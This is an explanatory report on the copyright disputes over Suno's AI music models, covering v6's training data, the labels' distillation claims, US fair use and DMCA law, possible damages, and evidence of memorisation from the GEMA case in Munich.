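Press accounts disagree about whose music was in v6 at launch. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* and Constantin's headline both say the training data included recordings from Warner and BMG. Axios mentions only licensed Warner music and user data, and reports that music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore "is now being added". Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music, while Believe and TuneCore said theirs would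 be included.

The dates fit Axios's account better. BMG signed its deal on 12 August, four weeks before the launch, and Believe announced its own the day before launch. Suno probably trained the version released on 9 September mainly on Warner's recordings, perhaps with some of BMG's. To add music later, Suno has to train the model further or replace it with a retrained version, so the name "v6" may cover several models with different training data.

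Suno says the user data it uses is limited to preference signals and excludes uploads, but its terms of service allow much more. They give Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over everything users submit and everything the service generates for them, and allow it to use this material to improve its AI models. The terms don't prove that Suno has done so, but its exclusion of uploads doesn't explicitly rule out using songs generated by its older models.

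Those models are no longer available to users. Constantin reports that Suno agreed to retire them when it settled with Warner in November 2025, and in August 2026 Suno announced that it would retire them all when the new generation launched. Retiring a model doesn't mean deleting it or the recordings it was trained on, and Suno presumably has to preserve both as evidence while the lawsuits continue. Retirement also doesn't remove anything v6 may have learned from the older models, which is what Universal and Sony now object to.

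### The labels' case against v6

Universal and Sony filed their second lawsuit on 18 September, nine days after the launch. Much of it concerns the older models. In their first case, the labels had named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. After they gained access to the training data, they identified another 60,202, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The judge had suggested a separate suit for the extra works.

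The labels make a new argument against v6. They say the value of their recordings passed into Suno's old models when Suno copied the recordings, then into the songs those models generated, and from those songs into v6. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, translates their description into German for the trade magazine MusikWoche. The labels argue that training a "new" model on the output of an infringing one only disguises the infringement. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) uses the verb "launder" in an account of the argument, *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*.

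They also allege that Suno used "knowledge distillation", a technique for training a new model to reproduce what an earlier one learned. They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". The phrase adapts a US criminal law term for evidence that police found through an unlawful search.

Their case seems to rest largely on Suno's public statements. Suno had said that v6 learned partly from users' interactions with the service. According to *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, the labels take "interactions" to include both the songs that the old models generated and signals about which songs users preferred. Schwarzkopp also points to Shulman's statement on Billboard's podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. This is a German summary of his remarks, though, and "outputs"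 could mean the songs themselves or what Suno learned from people's reactions to them.

Suno rejects the complaint as wrong on both the facts and the law. It said in its public reply that v6 learned from partners' licensed content, from its community and from the team's accumulated work. Two translations of the reply differ on what v6 learned from the community. Begeek gives the community's "creations and preferences", while 葉 gives its "interactions". If "creations" is accurate, Suno has confirmed that v6 learned from songs made by its users, most of which would have come from the older models. That would go well beyond the preference signals Suno described on launch day. If "interactions" is accurate, the reply adds nothing to what Suno had already said.

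The answer of 20 October doesn't seem to settle this. After the admissions about YouTube, Suno denied the remaining allegations, which presumably include those about v6.

### How a new model can inherit from an old one

Suppose an old model learned from Sony's soul recordings to place the voice slightly behind the beat. When users ask for a soul song, they get two versions, one with the voice behind the beat and one with it exactly on the beat. Most keep the first, and Suno records their choices. Suno then trains a new model on Warner's recordings, which contain both kinds of singing, and tunes it towards the versions users chose. The new model has never processed a Sony recording, but it places the voice behind the beat more often than it would have without that tuning.

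Little information passes from the old model to the new one this way. Each choice carries at most one bit, and tuning mostly strengthens what the new model could already do.

Suno could instead put the old model's soul songs into the new model's training set. This is technically feasible, since Muse was trained on songs from Suno v5. Each MusicGen token is one of 2,048 codebook entries and so holds up to 11 bits, which means a three-minute song of 36,000 tokens can carry up to 396,000 bits. The new model would learn the late phrasing directly, along with melodies and vocal tone, and it might also pick up any passage of a Sony recording that the old model had memorised.

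Distillation in the strict sense trains the new model to match all the probabilities that the old one gives to possible next tokens, by minimising

$$L=-\sum_t\sum_k p_{\text{old}}(k\mid x_{<t})\,\log p_{\text{new}}(k\mid x_{<t})$$

Here *k* runs through the possible tokens and x₍<t₎ is the music so far. L is lowest when the two models make the same predictions. Even if Warner owned every song used in this training, the new model would learn to match the predictions of a model trained on Sony's recordings. The strict method requires both models to use the same tokens, and Suno hasn't said whether v6 kept the old codec. Engineers also use "distillation" more loosely, for any training on another model's output, and the labels' description fits that sense too.

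The difference between preferences and audio is also smaller than it seems. A note that someone preferred song A to song B is of little use for training unless the software can also process both songs. If Suno used a reward model, that network was trained on the old songs and the music model received only its scores. If Suno used direct preference optimisation, v6 itself would have processed songs generated by the older models, though Suno could truthfully call the material preference data. Suno could have avoided this by collecting new preferences on songs from early versions of v6, but it would then have lost much of the benefit of its earlier data.

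The table compares these possibilities with what Suno has said.

| Route from the older models to v6 | What could pass to v6 | Suno's position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the old parameters | Potentially everything they had learned | Denies it: v6 was "trained entirely from scratch" |
| Research lessons | Knowledge of which designs work, but no music | Admits it |
| Preferences | Which generated songs people liked, and possibly the songs too, depending on the method | Admits using preferences, but hasn't said how |
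| Generated songs as training audio | Style, sound and possibly memorised passages | Unclear: described user data as preferences at launch, and accounts of its later reply differ |
| Matching the old models' predictions | Much of what they had learned | Denies the complaint generally, but its reported replies don't mention distillation |

Brody's explanation of why v6 is better partly weakens Suno's case. Asked how it could improve without Universal's and Sony's recordings, he told Music Business Worldwide that much of what makes these models better is "actually not the data" but research and tuning on preferences. That makes it more believable that v6 could do well on a smaller, licensed collection. But many of those preferences came from people comparing songs by the older models, so the more Suno credits them for the improvement, the more it implies that v6 depends on models trained on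 unlicensed music. Knowing that listeners like a voice to come in late is still very different from having a copy of a soul song, and the labels would have to show that v6's dependence on the older models extends to their recordings.

### What outsiders can check

Before the labels had access to Suno's files, they tested its service with prompts that described the subject, genre, instruments and vocal style of particular recordings. They reported that the results closely matched those recordings, and took this as proof that the recordings were in the training data. Suno denies that such similarities show this. A close enough match is good evidence, but a model can train on a recording without ever reproducing it, so failing to get a match is very weak evidence that the recording wasn't used.

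The same test would be harder to interpret with v6. If a song resembled a Universal artist's work, the resemblance might come from the old models, a similar singer in Warner's catalogue or a detailed description by the user. A better method is to check whether a model assigns one recording an unusually high probability compared with similar ones, which can be a sign that the recording was in its training data. That requires access to the model's probabilities, and Suno's users receive only finished audio. Outsiders also can't give v5 and v6 the same new prompts and compare the results, because the older models have been withdrawn.

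Warner can check which recordings it supplied, but that doesn't show what else Suno used. The 2026 hack revealed some of what Suno used for its older models, but the leaked code predates v6 by about two years.

Court disclosure has been far more effective, since it let the labels increase the number of recordings they named from 560 to more than 60,000. The exchange of evidence in the first case was due to close on 30 September, three weeks after v6 came out, so documents about v6 are more likely to emerge in the second case. The parties often keep such material confidential, and the public would then see only what appears in court filings. An independent auditor could examine the same records and publish the findings without releasing any music, if Suno handed over a complete set.

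The list of recordings used for v6's basic training would confirm or refute Brody's statement about Universal and Sony, but it might not resolve the labels' complaint. Even if every file on the list came from Warner, songs generated by the older models could have entered later, during tuning. An auditor would also need the preference data and any attached audio, as well as the training code and logs, from which they should be able to tell whether Suno ran an older model alongside v6 as its teacher.

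## Whether the training was lawful in the United States

Since Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube, the American lawsuits are mostly about whether the law excuses the copying. Judge Saylor, in the federal court in Boston, is hearing both of the labels' cases and probably won't decide that question before late 2027. Other judges have ruled on AI systems trained on books and legal texts, and Suno and the labels can each find support in those rulings.

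### Two lawsuits over the same models

In the first case, *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, the labels searched Suno's training data for recordings beyond their 560 examples. They used Audible Magic, a service that reduces audio to a compact "fingerprint" and looks for a match among known recordings. Negotiating access took most of 2025. The search ran from 3 November 2025 to 2 January 2026, according to Suno's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026). In May the labels asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*.

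Suno complained that the labels had designed the search badly and then waited four months after getting the results. The labels blamed Suno for withholding the data. Suno's more substantial objection was that a fingerprint match identifies a recording but doesn't prove who owns it. Copyright owners have to prove ownership work by work, and for 60,000 recordings that could mean finding contracts, many of them decades old, with thousands of artists.

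On 29 June a New York judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 already in dispute in its case against Udio, and Sony responded with a second lawsuit, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Saylor refused a similar request from the labels on 18 August, and they filed a second lawsuit against Suno a month later.

That complaint covers 60,202 recordings and makes three claims, PayAuthors reports. The first is for copying recordings made since 1972. The second is for copying older recordings, which federal law has protected only since 2018. The third is for bypassing YouTube's protection.

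### What US courts have decided so far

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judging fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it someone used, and the effect on its market. Judges weigh them together, and the first and fourth usually matter most. Fair use is a defence, so Suno has to prove it.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its Claude models on books and to scan purchased books for a permanent digital library. He held that filling that library with pirated copies was not fair use (Loeb & Loeb, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, in a deal approved in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked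 Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors. He found Meta's use of their books highly transformative, meaning it had a very different purpose from the originals, and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). But Chhabria thought authors with better evidence would often win, and he included songs among the works that AI could flood a market with.

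The first appeals court to rule on AI training, however, ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of legal points) to frame the questions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company had copied a rival's material for a very similar purpose.

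Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling extends. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rightsholders' view. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that Ross's AI was not generative. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of fair use and of merger, a doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The merger argument would do little to help Suno, because pop recordings are clearly creative.

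The pending case closest to Suno's in subject is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee denied them an order that would have stopped Anthropic from training on their lyrics during the case, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. Both sides have since asked her to decide the main questions without a trial. The RIAA and other music groups filed a brief supporting the publishers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic. At a hearing on 30 October 2026 Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which AI outputs were at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. No decision had been reported by early December.

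In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that some generative AI training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Using music as one of its examples, the Office considered training on sound recordings to generate new ones at best modestly transformative, because the original and generated recordings serve the same demand for entertainment. It also accepted that AI output could dilute a market without copying any particular work. The report is not law, but it fits the labels' case better than any of the court rulings on books.

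None of these decisions binds Saylor. His court answers to the First Circuit, which hasn't ruled on AI training.

### The purpose of the copying

According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), Suno told the court that its tool relies on a technological process "invisible to the public" that leads to a "non-infringing new product", and that this is "quintessential fair use". A similar argument succeeded in the early 1990s, when an appeals court let the game company Accolade copy Sega's software to learn how to make games for Sega's console. Accolade didn't sell those copies, and it used what it learned to make its own games.

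Suno is also helped by an unusual rule in copyright law, under which the copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual recorded sounds. A band can imitate a Sony recording in every detail without infringing that copyright, though it still needs the songwriters' permission. Suno (2025) relied on this rule when it asked the same court to dismiss part of an earlier suit by independent artists. If v5 generated a soul song with new audio that resembled a Sony record, Sony's recording copyright would not cover the new song.

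The labels reply that Suno copied music to make more music for the same listeners. They can cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Both pictures could illustrate a magazine article about Prince, and the Court held that Warhol's new style did not by itself make licensing his version fair use. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that this decision undermines the earlier fair use rulings that AI companies rely on.

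The books cases help Suno less than they first seem to. Alsup called Anthropic's use "spectacularly" transformative partly because Claude's output didn't resemble the books, as Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair use* points out. People also use Claude and Meta's models for tasks unrelated to reading a novel, such as writing code, whereas Suno's models make songs, the same kind of work they were trained on.

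*Ross* weakens Suno's defence more directly. Ross's users never saw the headnotes either. They typed a question and got back passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, so the output was lawful, but Ross still lost. Suno can answer that Ross wanted to replace one specific product, advertised against it and created nothing new. Those differences are real, but after this ruling Suno can't rely only on the fact that users don't see the process.

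How Suno obtained the recordings may also matter. Alsup judged Anthropic's library separately from the training, and wrote that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", as quoted in BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Complete Music Update overstates this when it says he ruled that fair use fails when training material comes from illegal sources. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as one step towards training. YouTube also differs from a pirate library because it has licences to stream much of its music. The labels could best fit Suno into Alsup's reasoning by showing that Suno kept the ripped files as a general collection, or that ripping them was itself unlawful.

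### The music and how much of it Suno copied

The second factor rarely decides a case, but it favours the labels here because the law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. The trial judge in *Ross* found that this factor favoured Ross because headnotes involve little creativity, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense*. Suno can't make that argument about pop songs, but it can say that it wanted only the "statistical insights" in them, such as how a bass line usually fits a drum pattern, which nobody owns.

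The third factor is more evenly balanced. Suno evidently copied whole songs, which counts against it, but courts have allowed complete copying when the new purpose needed it. Google, for example, scanned entire books to build its search service but showed readers only short extracts. In the 2025 *Ross* ruling, Judge Stephanos Bibas also gave this factor to Ross, because the public never received the headnotes. The same reasoning helps Suno if its models never reproduce their training recordings, but much less if they do.

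Suno also has to explain why it needed these particular recordings. Open research supports its case for using a lot of music, since LeVo 2 got noticeably worse when its developers cut its training data by more than half. But Suno now says that v6, trained without Universal's and Sony's catalogues, is its best model. If a good model doesn't need their recordings, it's harder to argue that copying them was necessary. The labels can make only limited use of this point, because they also claim that v6 secretly depends on their music.

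### The effect on the market

Universal and Sony can claim three kinds of harm. The simplest is substitution, in which people listen to a Suno song instead of one of the labels' recordings. The labels argue that the output competes with the recordings used to train Suno's model. Shulman's remark that most Suno songs never leave the service is a partial answer, since a birthday song for a child replaces very little. But some songs do reach streaming services, and even private songs may take up time people would otherwise have spent listening to records.

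The labels can also claim lost licence fees. Courts are wary of this argument because it can be circular. Almost any use could be licensed in theory, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, nobody could win on fair use. A leading appeals ruling from 1994 therefore counts only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for AI training. Bibas disagreed in *Ross*, holding that harm to a potential market for training data is enough (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

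For music, that market now exists. Suno has licences from Warner, BMG and Believe, and Udio has signed with Universal and Warner. By presenting v6 as a blueprint for the industry, Shulman helps the labels show that AI companies can and do pay for training. Suno's best reply is that it trained its first models years before these deals and signed its own while the industry was suing it.

The third claim, market dilution, is the most novel. Under this theory, AI output can harm a work's market by flooding it with substitutes, even if no song copies another. For example, a film company that used to license background music from Sony might instead choose from thousands of adequate AI tracks that cost almost nothing. Sony would lose the sale even though none of the tracks resembled the recording it would have licensed.

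Alsup rejected this kind of harm, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books. Shulman's comparison with a child is similar. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison was wrong, because one person with an AI model can produce countless works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. His objection is to the scale of competition that copying makes possible, and it fits Suno's output of seven million tracks a day well.

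Suno still has two good arguments against dilution. One is that copyright has never protected musicians from competition as such, and Congress expressly allowed imitations of sound recordings, so it would be odd to treat lawful imitations as legal harm. The labels can answer that a human imitator doesn't copy the recording, whereas Suno copied every recording it trained on.

The other argument is about causation. The labels have to show that AI songs take income from their recordings, and that they would have kept that income if Suno had not copied them. If v6 can flood the market after training only on licensed music, AI songs might have flooded it even without the copying. The labels can reply that Suno built its audience with the older models, and that a licensed competitor would have started later and had higher costs.

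Dilution will probably depend on evidence that neither side has yet made public. The second complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. This shows how much AI music there is, but uploads earn nothing until someone plays them. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they had no evidence of harm, so the labels have a strong reason to commission better studies before their expert reports are due.

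Universal and Sony have a stronger case than the writers who sued Meta, because Suno's product serves the same purpose as the recordings it copied and companies already pay for similar training. But a judge who followed Alsup on both transformation and market harm could rule for Suno. The special rule for imitations also gives Suno an argument that Anthropic and Meta didn't have.

### Bypassing YouTube's protection

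Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, which means decrypting, bypassing or otherwise defeating it without the copyright owner's authority. Circumvention is separate from infringement, and several courts have held that fair use is no defence to it, so Suno could win on training and still lose on this claim. But one appeals court, in a 2004 case about garage door openers, required some connection to infringement, and the First Circuit doesn't appear to have settled the question.

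The dispute over YouTube's "rolling cipher" depends on whether the cipher controls access or only prevents copying. Section 1201 bans bypassing a measure that controls access. If a measure only prevents copying, the law bans selling tools to bypass it but not the act itself, because some copying is fair use. The labels are suing under section 1201(a), which covers access. Suno says the first case may settle whether that section applies to the cipher, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

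Anyone can play a song on YouTube without a password or a payment, so one argument is that a person using YT-DLP already has access to the song and uses the program only to keep a copy. The labels can argue that YouTube gives the public access to a stream, while the cipher blocks access to the underlying file. The legal definition of an access control gives them some support, since it includes a process that a user's software normally has to go through to reach the work. YouTube's player has to work out the file's address before it can play anything. It probably doesn't matter that free software can do the same in seconds, because courts have generally asked how a protection normally works, not how hard it is to defeat.

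The labels' claims have survived early challenges. Hellerstein refused to dismiss the equivalent claims against Udio, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. Saylor allowed the labels to add the claim to the Boston case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true.

Suno also argues that the labels cannot bring this claim. The law allows a suit by anyone "injured" by the circumvention, and Suno says the labels were not. Complete Music Update takes the reasoning to be that the protection belongs to YouTube. This argument does not seem very strong, because the definition of circumvention refers to the authority of the copyright owner, and the cipher protects the labels' recordings. But the labels will still have to identify an actual injury, such as a lost licence fee or lost control over their files, and a breach of YouTube's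 rules would not be enough.

### Copyright misuse

Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, a defence that judges developed from patent law. An owner who uses a copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover can't enforce it until the misuse ends. In the leading case, from 1990, a software company's licence barred customers from writing competing programs. Suno alleges that the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

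If Saylor accepted this, it could block the infringement claims even if the training wasn't fair use, but the argument looks unlikely to succeed. Suing someone for copying your recordings is the ordinary use of a copyright, and owners are normally free to refuse a licence. Universal's deal with Udio also makes it harder to claim that the majors want to keep AI companies out of music altogether. Suno's argument would be stronger with evidence of a coordinated refusal to license, or of licence terms that restrict competing music the labels don't own. Senior executives' correspondence is the most likely place to find either, but in April 2026 a magistrate judge refused Suno's request to add Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, and Sony Music's, Rob Stringer, to the people whose files the labels must search.

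Suno has also pleaded that the labels' registrations are invalid and that any infringement was innocent. These defences could reduce the damages even if they don't defeat the case.

### What Suno could owe

A copyright owner can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of what the copying cost. The range is normally $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if it was innocent. The court makes one award per work, however many times Suno copied it. The table applies several possible rates to the two cases.

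| Award per recording | First case (560) | Second case (60,202) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the normal minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
| $3,000, roughly what *Bartz* paid per book | $1.7 million | $181 million |
| $22,500, a Boston jury's award in 2009 | $12.6 million | $1.35 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

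The Boston award was against Joel Tenenbaum, a student who had shared 30 songs online. The jury found that he had acted wilfully but gave the labels only 15 percent of the maximum, which the First Circuit upheld in 2013. At that rate, the second case would cost Suno about four and a half years of revenue at its February 2026 level. The $3,000 figure comes from the Anthropic settlement, which covered nearly 500,000 books. Both cases involved clearer piracy than ripping a licensed streaming site, although Tenenbaum, unlike Suno, didn't use the songs to build a business worth billions.

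Circumvention could add $200 to $2,500 for each act. If Suno bypassed the cipher once for every recording in the second case, the maximum would be $150.5 million. The number of acts could be much larger, since the leaked list of YouTube Music audio contained just over two million clips. At $2,500 each, those clips would come to about $5 billion, but many presumably belong to other companies, which would have to bring their own claims. The court must still decide what counts as one act.

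A $9 billion award is unlikely because the labels would have to win on fair use, prove that they own each recording and show that they registered it in time. They would then have to prove wilfulness, meaning that Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. An early Suno investor's comment about going without licences helps them prove this. Suno can cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as evidence that a reasonable company could believe training was fair use, though both rulings came after it had trained its first models.

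Suno may also argue that the songs on an album count as one work, which would reduce the total considerably. Courts in New York have accepted this for music issued as albums. The First Circuit looks at whether each part has its own economic value, and in 1993 it treated the episodes of a television series as separate works. People stream songs one at a time, so the argument is probably weaker in Boston.

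In 2019 a Virginia jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion, nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, but an appeals court later threw the award out. Even a small chance of such a verdict gives a company good reason to settle, and plaintiffs have good reason to settle too if they might win more than the company could pay. The large potential damages probably matter more in settlement talks than as a forecast of what a court would order.

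### When a ruling might come

*UMG Recordings v. Suno* was once expected to produce one of the next American rulings on AI and fair use. After a series of extensions, the date for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, had moved to 8 January 2027, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026) reported in March. The deadline for those requests later became 9 April. On 30 October Saylor moved it again and set this schedule for the first case:

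- 20 November 2026: the exchange of evidence on the section 1201 claim closes.
- 28 January 2027: the first expert reports are due.
- 22 June 2027: motions that could decide the case, including those on fair use, are due.

In *Concord*, the October hearing came a little over seven months after the publishers moved for summary judgment. The same interval here would put a hearing at the end of January 2028. Saylor could move faster, but the losing side would almost certainly appeal.

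Suno also asked on 30 October to pause the second case until Saylor has decided fair use in the first. It argues that the two cases share the same claims, facts and defences, and that it is preserving the relevant data. Anthropic made a similar request in March when music publishers sued it a second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026). Suno has a good chance of getting the pause because Saylor wrote in August that he could pause a parallel case. In June, Suno told him that the additional recordings belonged in a separate lawsuit, but it didn't mention that it would want that lawsuit paused.

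The labels' best objection is that the cases differ, because the second one includes v6. A pause could delay the evidence about how Suno trained v6 until 2028, while Suno keeps selling subscriptions to it. No decision on the pause had been reported by early December.

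## When an output resembles a known song or voice

In July 2026 a German court compared six well-known songs with music Suno's models generated, and concluded that the models had stored all six. Suno says its models contain only learned patterns. The question matters in the United States too, because the judges who excused AI training on books had seen no outputs that copied those books.

### How a model can reproduce a song without storing a file

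A song generator consists of parameters that training has adjusted to predict real recordings, and it contains no audio files. Thousands of songs usually pull the parameters in different directions, so the model learns general patterns, such as the tendency for a chorus to be louder than the verse. But if the training set contains one song many times, training adjusts the parameters much more towards predicting that exact song. A hit is likely to appear often on YouTube, in the official video as well as in lyric videos, television performances, compilations and fans' uploads.

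Copying a recording exactly is difficult. At MusicGen's rate of 200 tokens a second, five seconds of music takes 1,000 tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent, it will reproduce all 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. A melody is much easier to reproduce, because a different singer or a louder guitar changes the tokens but leaves the tune recognisable. So a model can copy a composition without copying any particular recording of it.

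An output is more likely to resemble a known song when the user pastes in that song's lyrics. Song generators learn from recordings paired with their words, and the words of "Forever Young" come with the same tune in nearly every version. A complete and distinctive lyric is therefore associated with one melody, unlike a line such as "I love you", which appears in thousands of songs. The pasted lyric also supplies the number of syllables, many of the stresses and the order of verses and choruses, so fewer features of the song are left for the model to generate.

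No model of ordinary size could memorise all 382,000 hours of audio in Suno's leaked file list, which would take up about 378 gigabytes at MusicGen's level of compression. A model as large as YuE2 occupies about 7 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. But a three-minute song needs only about 50 kilobytes at MusicGen's compression, so a model of that size would have room for many hit songs.

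### What tests of music models have found

Developers could measure memorisation, but few do, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out. One exception is *YuE*, whose developers deliberately made copying easy. They gave the model a 30-second excerpt and the original lyrics for each of 1,200 training songs, and had it generate 1,200 new ones. Then they compared the two sets with ByteCover2, software for recognising cover versions, which turns each song into a list of numbers and scores a pair by the angle between the lists:

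$$\text{similarity}(r,g)=\frac{r\cdot g}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here *r* is a training song and *g* is a generated one, and a score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. In the top 1 percent of scores, the developers found much less similarity than between known cover versions, and only moderate similarity compared with a collection of songs sorted by genre. They concluded that YuE recombines what it has learned.

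That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily have missed a few memorised songs. The developers appear to have scored all 1.44 million possible pairs, so the top 1 percent would contain 14,400. Only 1,200 of these pairs compared a generated song with its own source. If YuE had copied 30 songs, the overall distribution of scores would hardly have changed.

Later work suggests that YuE does copy some songs. According to the literature review in *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), researchers triggered replication by giving YuE the exact lyrics of existing songs. Their paper, *Bob's Confetti* (2025), also describes earlier experiments on other systems. In one, MusicGen reproduced exact or nearly exact fragments when researchers prompted it with clips from its training set. In another, Epple and colleagues added inaudible watermarks to training audio and found them in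 the output. The watermarks must have come from the recordings, since no description of a song would contain them. This doesn't prove that the model memorised whole songs, though, because a mark repeated across many recordings is easier to learn than any single recording.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (October 2026) tested a system that generates stems, the separate instrumental and vocal parts of a track, and records whose music went into each result. The researchers repeated the exact conditions the model had met in training, searched the training set for the closest matches to each new stem, and asked listeners to check them for copying. They found one copied recording that was missing from the system's record, and none when they used prompts from tracks the model had not been trained on. The count excludes any copying from rights holders who were listed in the record.

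The similarity measure affects the result. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a 2024 study of diffusion models in which comparing spectrograms (pictures of how loud each range of pitches is over time) caught copying more reliably than comparing general summaries of the sound. Comparing spectrograms works well for finding a copied recording, but it can miss the same tune in a new arrangement, which ByteCover2 is designed to catch.

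The same study found that memorisation increased as training sets got smaller. This could affect v6, which probably learned from fewer recordings than its predecessors. If v6 copies a Warner song, Suno at least has a licence from Warner.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, changing the error that training minimises, using a smaller model or screening prompts (*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, 2025). They can also steer the model away from memorised audio at each step of generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) reports that this reduced copying in an open model without retraining it.

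### GEMA v. Suno

The most detailed evidence about Suno's own models comes from the GEMA case. GEMA sued in Munich on 21 January 2025, after Suno did not answer its requests to take a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model and six works: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a hit for Helene Fischer; "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", recorded by Boney M.; Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young"; and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". GEMA claimed rights only in the music, not the lyrics, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on all six.

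#### The evidence from outputs

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a broad musical style, but specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they had to enter the same prompt 176 times to get the disputed version of "Atemlos" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". The other four songs took 14, 12, 8 and 4 attempts. GEMA has put AI versions and written melodies on its website for anyone to compare.

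Suno said the results came from "complex, iteratively refined prompts" that narrowed the range of music its model could produce. The judges called the prompts simple and open-ended. Suno's description doesn't fit prompts that GEMA repeated unchanged, but its point about narrowing is fair, because the lyrics determine much of a song's rhythm and "80s synth pop" implies certain chords and sounds.

They don't determine the tune, however. Suppose a melody has 20 notes and the style leaves only three plausible choices for each. That still allows about 3.5 billion melodies, and the chance of producing a particular one in 176 attempts is about 1 in 20 million. Real melodies are more predictable than this, and a court doesn't require every note to match, so a chance match is more likely than that. But the court was surely right to rule out coincidence for works of this length. GEMA could have made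 the case even stronger with a control test, by entering the lyrics of songs too recent to be in the training set, in the same styles and the same number of times, and checking how close the results came to the real tunes.

There is much less evidence about ordinary use. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar, argues in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* that courts should be suspicious of prompts designed to produce copies and should look at what the public does. He doubts that many people use Suno to hear "Rasputin". The judges reasoned that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so the market effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy. But GEMA measured that rate with the complete lyrics of a famous song, and most visitors presumably enter something else.

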